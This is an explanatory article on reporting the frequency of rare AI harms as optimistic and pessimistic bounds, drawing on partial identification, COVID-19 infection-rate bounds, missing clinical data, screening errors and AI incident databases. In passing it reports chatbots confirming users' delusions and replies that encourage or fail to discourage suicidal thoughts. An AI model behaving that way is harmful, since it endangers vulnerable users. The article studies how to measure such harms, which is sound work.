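# Reporting the frequency of rare catastrophic AI harms as a range

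## What is being counted, and why can one number mislead?

An estimate of how often AI systems cause serious harm can be a single figure or a range. The low end of the range, called the optimistic bound, is the lowest frequency consistent with the data and the stated assumptions, and the high end, called the pessimistic bound, is the highest. Economists and epidemiologists have used such ranges for decades, mostly when some of the data is missing. The data on catastrophic AI harms is very incomplete because the record is short, outsiders see little of it, and the worst events that people worry about have not happened.

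Most of the vocabulary comes from safety engineering. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, call the source of a danger a hazard and the adverse outcome a harm. They use the definition of risk in the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. An older definition, by Kaplan and Garrick (1981), separates a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. Engineers often multiply likelihood by consequences, and TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* gives the product in euros per year.

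A harm rate is the number of harmful events divided by exposure over a stated period. Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, counted in sessions, users, runs or years. Severity is how bad an event is once it happens, measured in deaths, money or another unit the analyst chooses.

Some harms are tail-dominated, meaning that most of the expected total comes from a few very large events. Suppose minor AI incidents cost society $10 million every year, and there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an event costing $100 billion. The rare event adds $100 million a year to the expected cost, ten times as much as the minor incidents. But a ten-year record has only about a 1% chance of containing such an event. An analyst with ten years of flawless data will almost certainly report an average of $10 million a year, which is one-eleventh of the true expected cost.

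### Small per query, large per year

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to one query in a million, and people send it a million queries a day. The expected number of harmful answers is then one a day. The chance of at least one on any given day is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

The expected number over a year is 365, so a year with none is extremely unlikely. Even if the harm were a thousand times rarer, at one query in a billion, there would still be a 31% chance of at least one in a year.

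Unlike the expected count, the 63% figure assumes that harmful answers occur independently. If they come in bursts of a hundred, for example because a trick prompt spreads among users, the average can still be one a day while roughly 99 days in 100 pass without any.

A published rate can also look small as a fraction and large as a count. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. It rated 0.076% of them as having severe "reality distortion potential", a category for cases such as a chatbot confirming a user's delusions. That is fewer than one in a thousand, but for a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day, it would come to about 76,000 a day.

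The rate also depends on the unit of exposure, such as users or messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) put possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages, a sevenfold difference for the same concern. For suicidal planning or intent, the share of weekly users was 0.15%, which the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts to 1.2 million people.

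An average can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, against under 1% for software development. If a company signed up a few million programmers, its overall rate would fall even though no one was safer.

None of these figures is quite a harm rate, either. OpenAI counted signs of distress among users, whatever the chatbot replied, and the 0.076% refers to conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, so both are closer to measures of hazard than of harm.

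### Frequencies and one-off events

The number of harmful sessions per million is a frequency, and anyone with access can measure it again by drawing another million sessions. The probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 expresses a degree of belief, because the years up to 2030 happen only once. Two careful people with the same evidence can assign different probabilities.

Analysts of natural disasters face the same difficulty. At Åknes in Norway, up to 100 million cubic metres of rock could slide towards Geiranger, one of the country's most visited tourist sites. There is no population of slopes like Åknes in which to count slides, and *On probability in risk analysis of natural disasters* uses the case to argue that analysts are wrong to interpret probability as frequency when data are this limited.

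Random sampling, corrections for imperfect detectors and long runs of tests all rely on repetition, so they suit frequencies. Extreme value statistics, which extrapolate from large recorded events to larger ones, need a history of comparable events. For a one-off event with no history, an analyst can use scenario models, expert judgement and any bounds that follow from explicit assumptions. Mixed cases are common. For example, an analyst might measure how often a model gives usable help with a dangerous task, then guess the chance that someone acts on it and succeeds. The product of the two is not a measured frequency, because one factor is a guess.

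### What a bigger sample cannot fix

An estimated harm rate can be wrong because of sampling error, missing or misclassified data, or a wrong model. Only sampling error shrinks as the sample grows. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, credits the economist Koopmans with formalising this point in 1949: statistical imprecision vanishes as the sample grows without limit, but identification problems, such as missing outcomes and measurement errors, persist. More data of the same kind will not fix these problems, though better data may.

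In the Claude study, Sharma and colleagues looked for "actualized" reality distortion as well as potential distortion. They counted it as actualized when the conversation contained signs that the user had adopted a false belief or acted on one. They found this in 0.048% of conversations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.045% to 0.052%. That interval accounts only for sampling error. They call their estimates a likely lower bound because someone who acts on bad advice and never returns to the chat leaves no trace in it. If half of the real cases left no trace, the true rate would be 0.096%, nearly double the top of the interval. A sample a hundred times larger would make the interval ten times narrower but wouldn't correct the undercount.

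Misclassification can inflate the count of a rare event. OpenAI compares its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, a test that is right 99.9% of the time would correctly flag about 100 who have the disease and wrongly flag about 1,000 who don't. OpenAI warns that when events are this rare, small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported figures.

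A wrong statistical model is harder to detect from the data. One modelling assumption is the independence behind the 63%, and another is that one week in December represents a whole year. The second looks doubtful because, in a separate set of conversations that users had given feedback on, Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not determine why. Touzet and colleagues add a problem specific to AI, which is that a system's outputs in the laboratory give little certainty about how it will behave elsewhere.

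### Four ranges that look alike

On the page, all of the following are two numbers with a dash between them.

A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. The procedure behind a 95% interval captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples, provided that everything else in the analysis is right. A Bayesian credible interval contains the true value with a stated probability, given the data and a prior, a distribution describing what the analyst believed before seeing the data. A partially identified set contains every value that the data and the stated assumptions leave possible, however large the sample, and it gives no reason to think the middle is more likely than the ends. A range of scenarios is the spread of answers across the cases that someone thought to try.

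*Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* (Gustafson and McCandless, 2010) shows how much the choice matters. They reanalyzed a 1970s study of 367 patients and 643 controls that had linked coffee to pancreatic cancer. The odds ratio, which measures the strength of the link and equals 1 when there is none, was 2.75, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.66 to 4.55. They then assumed that an unmeasured trait was related to both coffee drinking and cancer, and recomputed the estimate under eight scenarios for it. The point estimates ran from 2.16 to 3.34, a range narrower than the confidence interval only because it left out sampling error. Taking the lowest and highest ends of all eight confidence intervals gave 1.31 to 5.52, which they consider highly conservative.

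Finally, they drew 50,000 scenarios at random from a probability distribution and got a range of 1.64 to 4.59, almost the same as the original confidence interval. This is little reassurance, because their distribution made the hidden trait as likely to mask the link as to exaggerate it, so the corrections largely cancelled out. A lopsided distribution would have moved the range.

Optimistic and pessimistic bounds are the two ends of a partially identified set. For example, suppose a log contains 10 million sessions. Reviewers can read 9.8 million of them and find 98 harmful, or 10 per million. The other 200,000 are unreadable, perhaps because users deleted them. Sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 12 per million for the readable sessions. The rate for the whole log depends on what the analyst assumes about the unreadable sessions.

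| Assumption about the unreadable sessions | Optimistic bound (per million) | Pessimistic bound (per million) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 20,009.8 |
| Harmful at most ten times as often as the readable ones | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| Harmful exactly as often as the readable ones | 10 | 10 |

The analyst made more assumptions in the bottom row than in the top row but had no new evidence. "Optimistic" and "pessimistic" therefore describe the assumptions behind each bound, and a bound reported without its assumption is close to meaningless.

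The top row comes from setting every missing outcome to its lowest possible value, then to its highest, which is the most basic method in the literature on partial identification. Each end of the resulting range still has to be extended outwards by a margin for sampling error. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) takes both steps for a different problem.

### Manski's complaint, and the reply to it

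Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, calls the trade-off in that table the Law of Decreasing Credibility, meaning that stronger assumptions make an inference less credible. The assumption in the bottom row is a case of what statisticians call "missing at random". Manski thinks this assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment, and it seems unlikely to hold for deleted chats, because people may have deleted them for what they contained.

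Manski's wider complaint is against "incredible certitude", the habit of reporting exact figures that rest on unsupported assumptions. In *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2020), he applies it to official infection and fatality rates, which policy makers commonly took at face value although his own bounds on them were wide. He also criticises "wishful extrapolation", which means applying a finding to new conditions on untenable assumptions, and "dueling certitudes", which are contradictory predictions that each come without a margin of error. Readers of expert forecasts about AI will recognise the second problem.

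The usual objection to a range is that people need a single number. Manski (2018), in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, recalls the econometrician Jerry Hausman telling him at a 1988 conference that a client has no use for a bound and needs a point estimate. A single figure does make a decision easier to compute, and it lets a group work from the same premise. Some rules also require one. For example, the United States apportions House seats using census counts known to contain errors, because each state must be given a definite number of seats. Manski accepts the need for a single number in such cases. Bounds can also be too wide to help. The statistician William Cochran, who proposed worst-case treatment of missing survey answers with two colleagues in 1954, later played the idea down because the resulting errors were too large to be useful. A pessimistic bound of 20,009.8 per million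 is open to the same objection.

The columnist Mark Buchanan describes an economic forecaster, Conerly, who declines to put numbers on his uncertainty because he thinks doing so would mislead. His objection is a fair warning against a made-up probability distribution, but it has less force against a bound, because giving a bound doesn't require saying how likely any value within it is.

Manski's best answer to the demand for a single number is that someone who treats it as the truth has no reason to pay for more information or to hedge. In the example, a company that believes the rate is 10 per million will never spend money finding out what happened in the unreadable sessions, though those sessions account for the whole gap between 9.8 and 20,009.8. Manski also doubts that people are generally unable to cope with uncertainty. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty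 Analysis*, which explains the European food safety authority's approach, also says that many risk managers and members of the public want to hear about uncertainty, but that the evidence is mixed on whether hearing about it lowers their trust.

The Congressional Budget Office gives Congress single-figure forecasts of how a bill will affect the deficit. As a compromise, Manski proposes that the office publish a low and a high figure and, if the rules require a single figure, choose one between them by a fixed convention. The owner of the session log could likewise publish 9.8 and 11.8, with a working figure of 10, and state alongside them the assumption about unreadable sessions that lowered the upper figure from 20,009.8.

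## How do epidemiologists bound a rate when most cases go unseen?

Reviewers could read 98% of the session log. Early in an epidemic the proportions are closer to the reverse, because health services have tested one or two people in a hundred and know nothing directly about the rest. Undetected AI harms leave a similar gap. To bound the infection rate, researchers start from an identity that holds for any disease:

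infection rate = (rate among tested × share tested) + (rate among untested × share untested).

Suppose a country has tested 2% of its population, the tests are never wrong, and 30% of the people tested are positive. The infected people found by testing make up 30% × 2%, or 0.6%, of the population. The infection rate among the other 98% is unknown.

Without any assumptions, the infection rate among untested people could be anything from 0% to 100%. The rate for the whole population is then between 0.6%, if none of them is infected, and 0.6% + 98% = 98.6%, if all of them are. The gap between these bounds is 98 percentage points, the share of people who weren't tested. Extra testing therefore narrows the gap very slowly, and the country would have to test half its population to bring it down to 50 points.

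An assumption can narrow the range much faster. If doctors reserve tests for people with symptoms or a known contact, we can reasonably assume that the infection rate among untested people is no higher than the 30% found among tested people. The upper bound then falls to 0.6% + (30% × 98%) = 30%. The lower bound stays at 0.6%, because it's still possible under this assumption that no untested people are infected.

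Now suppose that 0.01% of the population has died of the disease. The fatality rate is deaths divided by infections, so the highest infection rate gives the lowest fatality rate. Dividing 0.01% by 30% gives 0.03%, and dividing it by 0.6% gives 1.7%. The assumption about untested people raised the lower bound from 0.01% to 0.03% but did not change the upper bound.

Dividing deaths by confirmed cases also gives that upper figure of 1.7%. In March 2020 the head of the World Health Organization said that about 3.4% of reported COVID-19 cases had died, and many people took this for the fatality rate. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, point out that it was an upper bound on that rate if officials had recorded deaths accurately.

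### Illinois, New York and Italy

Manski and Molinari applied the method to official counts of tests and positive results from 16 March to 6 April 2020. Because tests make mistakes, the two researchers also had to make assumptions about accuracy. They treated every positive result as correct, since specialists considered false positives very unlikely. But a poor swab can easily miss the virus, so they assumed that between 10% and 40% of people who tested negative had it anyway. As in the simple example, they assumed that untested people were no more likely than tested people to have the virus.

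Italy, for example, had tested 1.2% of its population by 6 April, and 18.4% of those tests were positive. If 40% of the negative results were wrong, another 32.6% of tested people had the virus, for a total of 51%. Assuming untested people were no more likely to have it, 51% is the upper bound for the whole country. The lower bound applies if only 10% of the negative results were wrong and no untested person had the virus. In that case, 26.6% of the tested people had it, or 0.3% of all Italians.

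The bounds were 0.1% and 51.7% for Illinois, and 0.8% and 64.5% for New York. These ranges are very wide, but each would have spanned more than 98 percentage points without any assumption about untested people.

Manski and Molinari also used the fact that the share of people who have ever had the virus cannot fall over time, so a lower bound for one date holds for every later date. This raised some of the lower bounds a little. As an illustration, they then used a guess by Anthony Fauci, the American infectious disease official, that 25% to 50% of infections cause no symptoms. If only people with symptoms were tested, at least a quarter of infected people were never tested, which raises each lower bound by a third (from 0.8% to 1.1% in New York) and leaves the upper bounds unchanged. Fauci had said he had no scientific data to support the figure, and Manski and Molinari do not endorse it.

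For Italy, they could also bound the fatality rate between 0.1% and 8.6%. Dividing deaths by confirmed cases gave 12.5%. Their upper bound is lower because they assumed that at least 10% of negative test results were wrong, which adds infections to the denominator. They warn that some deaths may have gone unrecorded and that recently infected people might still die of the virus.

Manski and Molinari saw no credible basis for the stronger assumptions needed to make the range narrower than half the population, but they say anyone who can defend such an assumption is free to add it. More data of the same kind barely helped. Manski later gave bounds for Illinois of 0.4% to 52.5% for 24 April, after nearly three more weeks of testing. Testing people at random would have helped far more, because the rate among tested people would then have been a fair estimate for everyone else.

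### Stoye's objection

Manski and Molinari's upper bound of 51% on the share of Italians who had the virus depended heavily on the assumption that up to 40% of negative results were wrong. Stoye (2020) showed in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* that, under this assumption, the upper bound could not have fallen below 40% even if every test in Italy had come back negative.

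The assumption also implies that the test misses an implausibly large share of infections, which they did not spell out. When 10% of tests are positive, the test would catch only 22% to 53% of the infections among tested people. Medical studies at the time suggested that it caught at least 70%.

Stoye therefore started from the test's sensitivity, the share of infected people who test positive, and assumed it was between 70% and 95%. Dividing the share of positive results by the sensitivity gives the infection rate among tested people. For Italy on 6 April, the lowest sensitivity gives an upper bound of 18.4% ÷ 0.7 = 26.3%, about half the earlier one.

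| 6 April 2020 | Share tested | Share of tests positive | Infection rate, Manski and Molinari | Infection rate, Stoye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 0.5% | 19.5% | 0.1% to 51.7% | 0.1% to 27.9% |
| New York | 1.7% | 40.8% | 0.8% to 64.5% | 0.7% to 58.3% |
| Italy | 1.2% | 18.4% | 0.3% to 51.0% | 0.2% to 26.3% |

The change mattered because some people were speculating that COVID-19 was no deadlier than flu, which would mean a fatality rate of around 0.1%. On the data up to 24 April, Manski and Molinari's assumptions gave a lower bound of 0.10% for Italy, which could not rule this out. Stoye's assumptions gave 0.26%, and his lower bound had been above 0.1% since 29 March. His range still spanned several percentage points, but it was enough to settle the question because only the lower end mattered.

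Stoye's range for the fatality rate was still no narrower overall, because the upper bound rose from 7.7% to 12.8%. A more sensitive test misses fewer infections, which leaves a smaller denominator. His assumptions made it easier to tell whether the disease was at least as deadly as flu, but harder to tell how deadly it could be.

Stoye also tried assumptions about how well doctors targeted tests at infected people. If the odds of getting a test were at least twice as high for infected people as for others, the lower bound on Italy's fatality rate rises from 0.26% to 0.46%. If they were at least five times as high, it rises to 1.02%. Lowering the upper bound requires assuming a maximum instead. If the odds were at most 100 times as high, the upper bound falls from 12.8% to 9.1%. Stoye accepts that these results are less credible, as Manski's Law of Decreasing Credibility would predict.

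He seems right to use sensitivity as the input, since laboratories can measure it and had begun to. It is less certain that 70% was low enough. He notes some evidence that tests catch fewer infections among people without symptoms, although few such people were getting tests in April 2020.

Sampling error has little effect on these bounds. Manski and Molinari gave no confidence intervals, because they had complete counts of tests for each place. Stoye calculates that allowing for sampling error would change his bounds by about as much as rounding does.

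### Filling in the missing patients

Medical researchers usually have a milder version of the problem because they lose track of only a minority of patients. Best-case and worst-case imputation treats these patients like the unreadable sessions in the log, counting them all as successes and then all as failures.

*Bridging the Gap Between Treatment and Accountability* (Sabisa, Faye and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to routine records from two rural clinics in South Africa, covering 402 patients who started treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis between 2020 and 2024. The register listed patients as "not evaluated" when staff had not assigned them an outcome. Among patients with multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, the share not evaluated rose from zero in 2021 to 30.8% in 2024. Over the same period the recorded success rate fell from 80.9% to 38.5%, which looks like a collapse in care.

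But 38.5% is the worst case, because it counts every unevaluated patient as not having succeeded. Leaving those patients out gives 56%, and the rate would be 69% if all of them had succeeded. The fall since 2021 could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 42 points. The percentages also imply only 26 such patients in 2024, so a 12-point fall could easily be chance.

Three patients started treatment for the most resistant form of the disease in 2023 or 2024. The clinics evaluated none of them, so the range for their success rate is 0% to 100%.

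Sabisa and colleagues doubt that the outcomes were missing at random, because patients who died outside the health system or dropped out of treatment are harder to trace. That is a reason to give the lower end more weight, although they also mention innocent explanations such as late data entry and unrecorded transfers to other clinics.

The range gets wider when researchers compare two treatments, because the missing outcomes could be mostly good in one group and mostly bad in the other. Higgins, White and Wood (2008), in *Imputation methods for missing outcome data in meta-analysis of clinical trials*, pooled 17 trials comparing the antipsychotic haloperidol with a placebo for schizophrenia. Among patients with known outcomes, those on haloperidol were 1.57 times as likely to improve, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.28 to 1.92.

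In the worst case for the drug, every missing patient on haloperidol failed to improve and every missing patient on placebo got better. The ratio falls to 0.94, slightly worse than placebo. The best case gives 2.42. Two trials caused most of this spread. They had lost 41% and 50% of their patients and together carried about half the weight in the pooled result.

The usual criticism of these extremes is that they are too far-fetched to be informative. Higgins and colleagues call them "rather unlikely scenarios", and it is hard to see why dropouts from one group would all fail while dropouts from the other all recovered. They suggest limiting how much the missing patients can differ from the observed ones. If the odds of improvement among missing patients are between half and double the odds among observed patients, the ratio lies between 1.41 and 1.76, and haloperidol still looks better than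 a placebo. The limit of two is a judgement, and they recommend asking experts in the field to set it.

Bounds can be wide even with ordinary amounts of missing data. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues, 2026) uses insurance records for 11,618 older Americans with schizophrenia to test whether people who took haloperidol were less likely to get diabetes within a year than those who took other antipsychotics. If outcomes were missing for reasons unrelated to diabetes, haloperidol lowered the risk by 12 percentage points. With no assumption about the missing outcomes, the effect could be anything from a 36-point reduction to a 24-point increase.

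That range is 60 points wide, which is the missing share in one group plus the missing share in the other. It includes zero, so without further assumptions we cannot tell from the data whether haloperidol raises or lowers the risk. The study's ranges for four other antipsychotics also include zero. Rubinstein and colleagues say that such bounds are often "overly wide" when much of the data is missing.

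They address this by asking how bad the missing data would have to be to overturn the result. They call an outcome informatively missing if the reason it is missing may also affect the outcome, as when a patient leaves because of side effects that also raise the risk of diabetes. They assumed that these patients had at least as high a risk as similar patients with known outcomes. Under that assumption, haloperidol still lowers the risk of diabetes if no more than 40% of the missing outcomes are informatively missing. Haloperidol also appeared to reduce psychiatric hospital admissions, but that result holds only up to a limit of 5%. A doctor who has no view on a 60-point range may still have a fair idea whether 5% is plausible. Both limits also assume that the researchers adjusted for every relevant difference between people on different drugs.

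Assuming the worst case for every missing result is a poor way to get a single estimate. In *Comparison of methods to handle missing values in a binary index test*, Juljugin, Stahlmann and Zapf (2026) simulated studies of medical tests in 729 scenarios and compared seven ways of dealing with missing results. The worst-case method gave biased estimates even when results went missing by chance, though they credit it with setting a good lower bound. Multiple imputation, which predicts each missing result from the patient's other data, was nearly unbiased when those data explained why the result was missing. But when the chance of a result going missing depended on the result itself, all seven methods were substantially biased. Sabisa and colleagues worry most about this situation, in which bounds are safer to report than a single estimate.

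### When the condition is rare

False positives hardly affected the bounds in the Italian data. If the test wrongly gave a positive result to one uninfected person in a thousand, that would account for at most 0.1 of the 18.4 percentage points. The same error rate would make an estimate for a rare condition almost useless.

If a health service screens 10 million people for a condition that affects 1 in 100,000, ten times rarer than the one in OpenAI's comparison, about 100 of them have it. A test with 90% sensitivity finds 90 of those cases. If the test's specificity, the share of people without the condition who correctly test negative, is 99.9%, it also gives a positive result to about 10,000 people who don't have the condition. Only 90 of the roughly 10,090 positives are real, or 0.9%. Perfect sensitivity would barely raise that share, because there would still be only 100 real cases among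 about 10,100 positives.

An analyst who knows the error rates can correct for them with a standard formula, which Stoye gives as

prevalence = (share positive + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, 0.1009% of people test positive and the expected false positives are 0.1%. Subtracting the second figure from the first and dividing by 0.899 gives 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, which is the correct rate.

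The formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a tiny error in either one can be much larger than the difference. Suppose the specificity could be anywhere from 99.89% to 99.91%. At 99.89%, the analyst should expect 11,000 false positives, which is more than the total number of positives. Every positive could therefore be false, and the optimistic bound is zero. At 99.91%, the formula gives about 12 in 100,000. With a true rate of 1 in 100,000, an uncertainty of 0.01 percentage points either way in the specificity produces a range of 0 to 12 in 100,000.

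Measuring specificity well enough to rule out a prevalence of zero would require testing nearly 50 million people known not to have the condition. Even if the specificity were known exactly, chance could change the number of false positives by about 200 in either direction, and there are only 90 real cases to detect.

Retesting only the people who tested positive takes much less work. If the second test is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, it would confirm 81 of the 90 real cases and only about 10 of the 10,000 false ones, so most of the remaining positives would be real. But if the false positives have a cause that affects both tests, they will remain. The same arithmetic applies to software that scans chat logs for a one-in-100,000 danger, where the second test would usually be a person reading the flagged conversations.

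As Manski explains, researchers often measure a test's sensitivity and specificity in special groups whose true condition they can establish, then assume that the figures hold for everyone else. To work out how often a positive result is correct, they also need to know how common the condition is, which may be what they are trying to find out. For COVID-19 antibody tests, the US Food and Drug Administration assumed that 5% of people had had the virus, while stating that it did not know the true figure. At that rate, about 98% of positive results from the test in the example would be correct, compared with less than 1% at a rate of 1 in 100,000.

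### Cases that would never have done harm

Screening can also find real cases that would never have caused harm. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that an unscreened woman would die of something else without ever knowing she had one. Diagnosing such a cancer is called overdiagnosis. Nobody can tell which diagnoses are overdiagnoses, so researchers compare the number of cancers in screened and unscreened groups and look for an excess in the screened group.

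Published estimates of overdiagnosis differ widely, partly because researchers divide the excess cancers by different totals. In 2012, an independent panel chaired by the epidemiologist Michael Marmot reviewed breast screening in the UK and calculated two rates from the same trials. Overdiagnosis was about 11% of the cancers found during the screening years and the long follow-up, and about 19% of those found during the screening years alone.

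A made-up example shows how this happens. Two groups of women are alike, except that one has ten years of screening.

| Cancers diagnosed | Screened group | Unscreened group | Excess so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| During ten years of screening | 500 | 350 | 150 |
| In the ten years afterwards | 400 | 450 | 100 |

After ten years the screened group has 150 more cancers, but some of these are cancers that screening found early. Over the next ten years the unscreened group catches up by 50, which leaves 100 overdiagnosed cases. These are 11% of the 900 cancers found in the screened group over all twenty years, and 20% of the 500 found during screening. A researcher who followed the same women but stopped counting after ten years would have reported 150 out of 500, or 30%.

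The follow-up therefore has to be long enough for the unscreened group to catch up. It can also be too long in one sense, because every later cancer adds to the denominator and lowers the percentage, even when the number of overdiagnosed women stays the same.

Newer estimates of overdiagnosis vary even more for ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of the disease in which abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts and may or may not become invasive cancer. Poelhekken, Greuter and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of follow-up, screening age, interval, and compliance on overdiagnosis*, put the published range at 20% to 91%. They used a computer model to study how much the estimate depends on the length of follow-up and the way a programme runs, including the ages it covers and how many women attend. Their standard case was screening every two years from age 50 to 74, with 76% of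 women attending and 25 years of follow-up. Poelhekken, Greuter and colleagues (2025), in *Overdiagnosis of ductal carcinoma in situ by grade and definition*, compared expressing overdiagnosis as a number of cases, a rate per 100,000 screened women and a proportion. Estimates for ductal carcinoma in situ are not comparable with the UK panel's 11% and 19%, which cover breast cancer more broadly.

Estimates also depend on a guess about what would have happened without screening. A Norwegian analysis, *Quality‐adjusted life years in the presence and absence of organized mammographic screening*, assumed that the rate of breast cancer, excluding overdiagnosed cases, had stayed at its level from 1980 to 1985, before the screening programme began. If breast cancer would have become more common anyway, this assumption counts some of that increase as overdiagnosis. The main model in the analysis treated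 a fixed proportion of the cancers found by screening as overdiagnosed. An alternative model tied the number of overdiagnosed women to the rate of cancer before screening started, regardless of how many cancers screening found.

The estimates from 20% to 91% answer somewhat different questions, and the true value for a particular programme could lie outside that range. They are therefore not bounds in the sense used for Italy's infection rate. To get proper bounds, a researcher would first have to fix the denominator and the length of follow-up, then calculate how much the estimate could vary under stated assumptions about cancer rates without screening.

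## What range do existing records of AI harm support?

Public records of AI harm lack the denominator needed to calculate a harm rate. The two best known are the AI Incident Database, which listed 1,460 incidents by mid-2026, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which listed 9,218. Both draw mainly on news reports, and neither records how many people used the systems involved, so an analyst has to find that number elsewhere.

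The count of recorded harms should give a lower bound, since the true number can't be smaller. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, and explain why the bound is usually far below the true number. A harm has to pass six stages to enter a database: it must be detectable, someone must recognise that AI was involved, a record must survive, the record must reach someone willing to report it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition. If half of the harms that reached each stage passed it, 1 in 64 would end up in the database, and if 40% did, 1 in 244 would. Nobody knows the real proportions, so an analyst can't simply scale the count up.

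Some AI harms are much more likely to be reported than others. A shocking chatbot reply to an American user may go viral, while a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may never make the news. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 incidents, warns that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

Changes in the count are also hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, says that public attention to AI increases reporting while journalists' loss of interest in routine incidents reduces it, and judges the second effect to be much larger. Entries also vary in how many victims they cover. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for investment scams using deepfakes in 2025, they found 21 matches, which they estimated to cover anywhere from 23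 to 970,166 victims. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, records each event once, regardless of the number of victims, and states that none of its counts estimates how common such failures are.

Even a lower bound based on these records can be too high. The OECD monitor groups news articles within a rolling four-day window, so an article that appears a week after the others may be counted as a second incident. Both the monitor and the AI Incident Database also contain composite stories, in which a journalist describes a pattern of harm rather than a particular event. Other entries report safety tests, in which researchers provoked a bad reply and no user was involved. The AI Incident Database also accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event", so an entry doesn't establish that the harm occurred.

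Mengesha and colleagues argue that harms are so underreported that a database with some overcounting still gives a reasonable lower bound for most of them. That is probably right for common harms, but when the true number of events is zero or one, a single duplicate or test report puts the lower bound above the true number.

### The monitoring framework

Mengesha and colleagues begin with a "monitoring question", which specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts, and what period is covered. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure separately for two periods. This is meant to show whether harm rose because the system became more dangerous or because people used it more.

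The framework sorts each estimate into one of four tiers, and the final result gets the confidence level of its weakest input.

| Tier | Where the estimate comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A direct count from an authoritative source | Crashes that makers of self-driving cars must report |
| 2 | Several partial sources combined | Conversations about suicide, from user numbers and survey-like percentages |
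| 3 | A range from experts | Wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition |
| 4 | No estimate | AI-enabled data breaches at large financial firms |

An estimate falls into the fourth tier if experts can't agree or if the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude (a factor of 100). Mengesha and colleagues call this "principled abstention" and treat it as a finding. For wrongful arrests, the public figures were a few documented cases a year and about 60,000 searches by federal agencies over several years, which are four orders of magnitude apart.

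The rule prevents an analyst from presenting a guess as an estimate, but it can also discard useful information. The session log's bounds of 9.8 and 20,009.8 per million would fail the test. A company that had promised to stay below 5 per million would still learn from the lower bound that it had broken its promise.

If neither estimate is discarded, the analyst compares their trends. A harm is "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure are both rising, and "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling. It is "concentrating" if exposure is falling but harm per exposure is rising, and "receding" if both are falling. The label doesn't indicate how large the harm is.

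Self-driving cars are the easiest case. Chen, Chhun and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that working out risk from an incident database requires knowing how many systems are in use and what share of incidents people report. For self-driving cars, mandatory crash reports supply the reported share. US regulators recorded 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles even though the number of crashes nearly doubled.

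The mileage is less certain than the crash count. The 2025 estimate depends on the share of US driverless miles driven by Waymo, the largest operator. Mengesha and colleagues averaged two figures for this share, 49% and 68%. Using each figure separately gives a range of 4.4 to 7.5 crashes per million miles, which is still below the 2024 estimate.

Reporting laws will help outsiders much less with the most severe AI harms. California requires a handful of leading developers to report catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control, and New York will do so from 2027. Neither state requires the reports to be public.

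### Chatbots and self-harm

The framework's main case concerns conversations in which Americans seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The monitoring question is how many of these conversations each year include a reply that encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

Mengesha and colleagues first had a language model search the AI Incident Database. It found two matching entries for 2024, both suicides, and 12 for 2025. It estimated two harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Six of the 2025 entries concerned individual people, three were safety tests and three were composite stories. Two of the composite stories account for nearly all of the increase. One reported OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other an assessment of chatbot characters designed to promote various harms.

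Neither story reports how many conversations included a bad chatbot reply, so 10,014 is not a lower bound on the answer to the question. Under the framework, analysts also should not infer a trend from a database with fewer than three matches in either year, and 2024 had two. Mengesha and colleagues nonetheless say the database figures are consistent with the direction of their main estimate. This is weak support for the estimate, which relies on the same OpenAI publication.

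The OECD monitor returned eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and composite stories, one case remained for 2024, with one person harmed, and three remained for 2025, with four people harmed in total.

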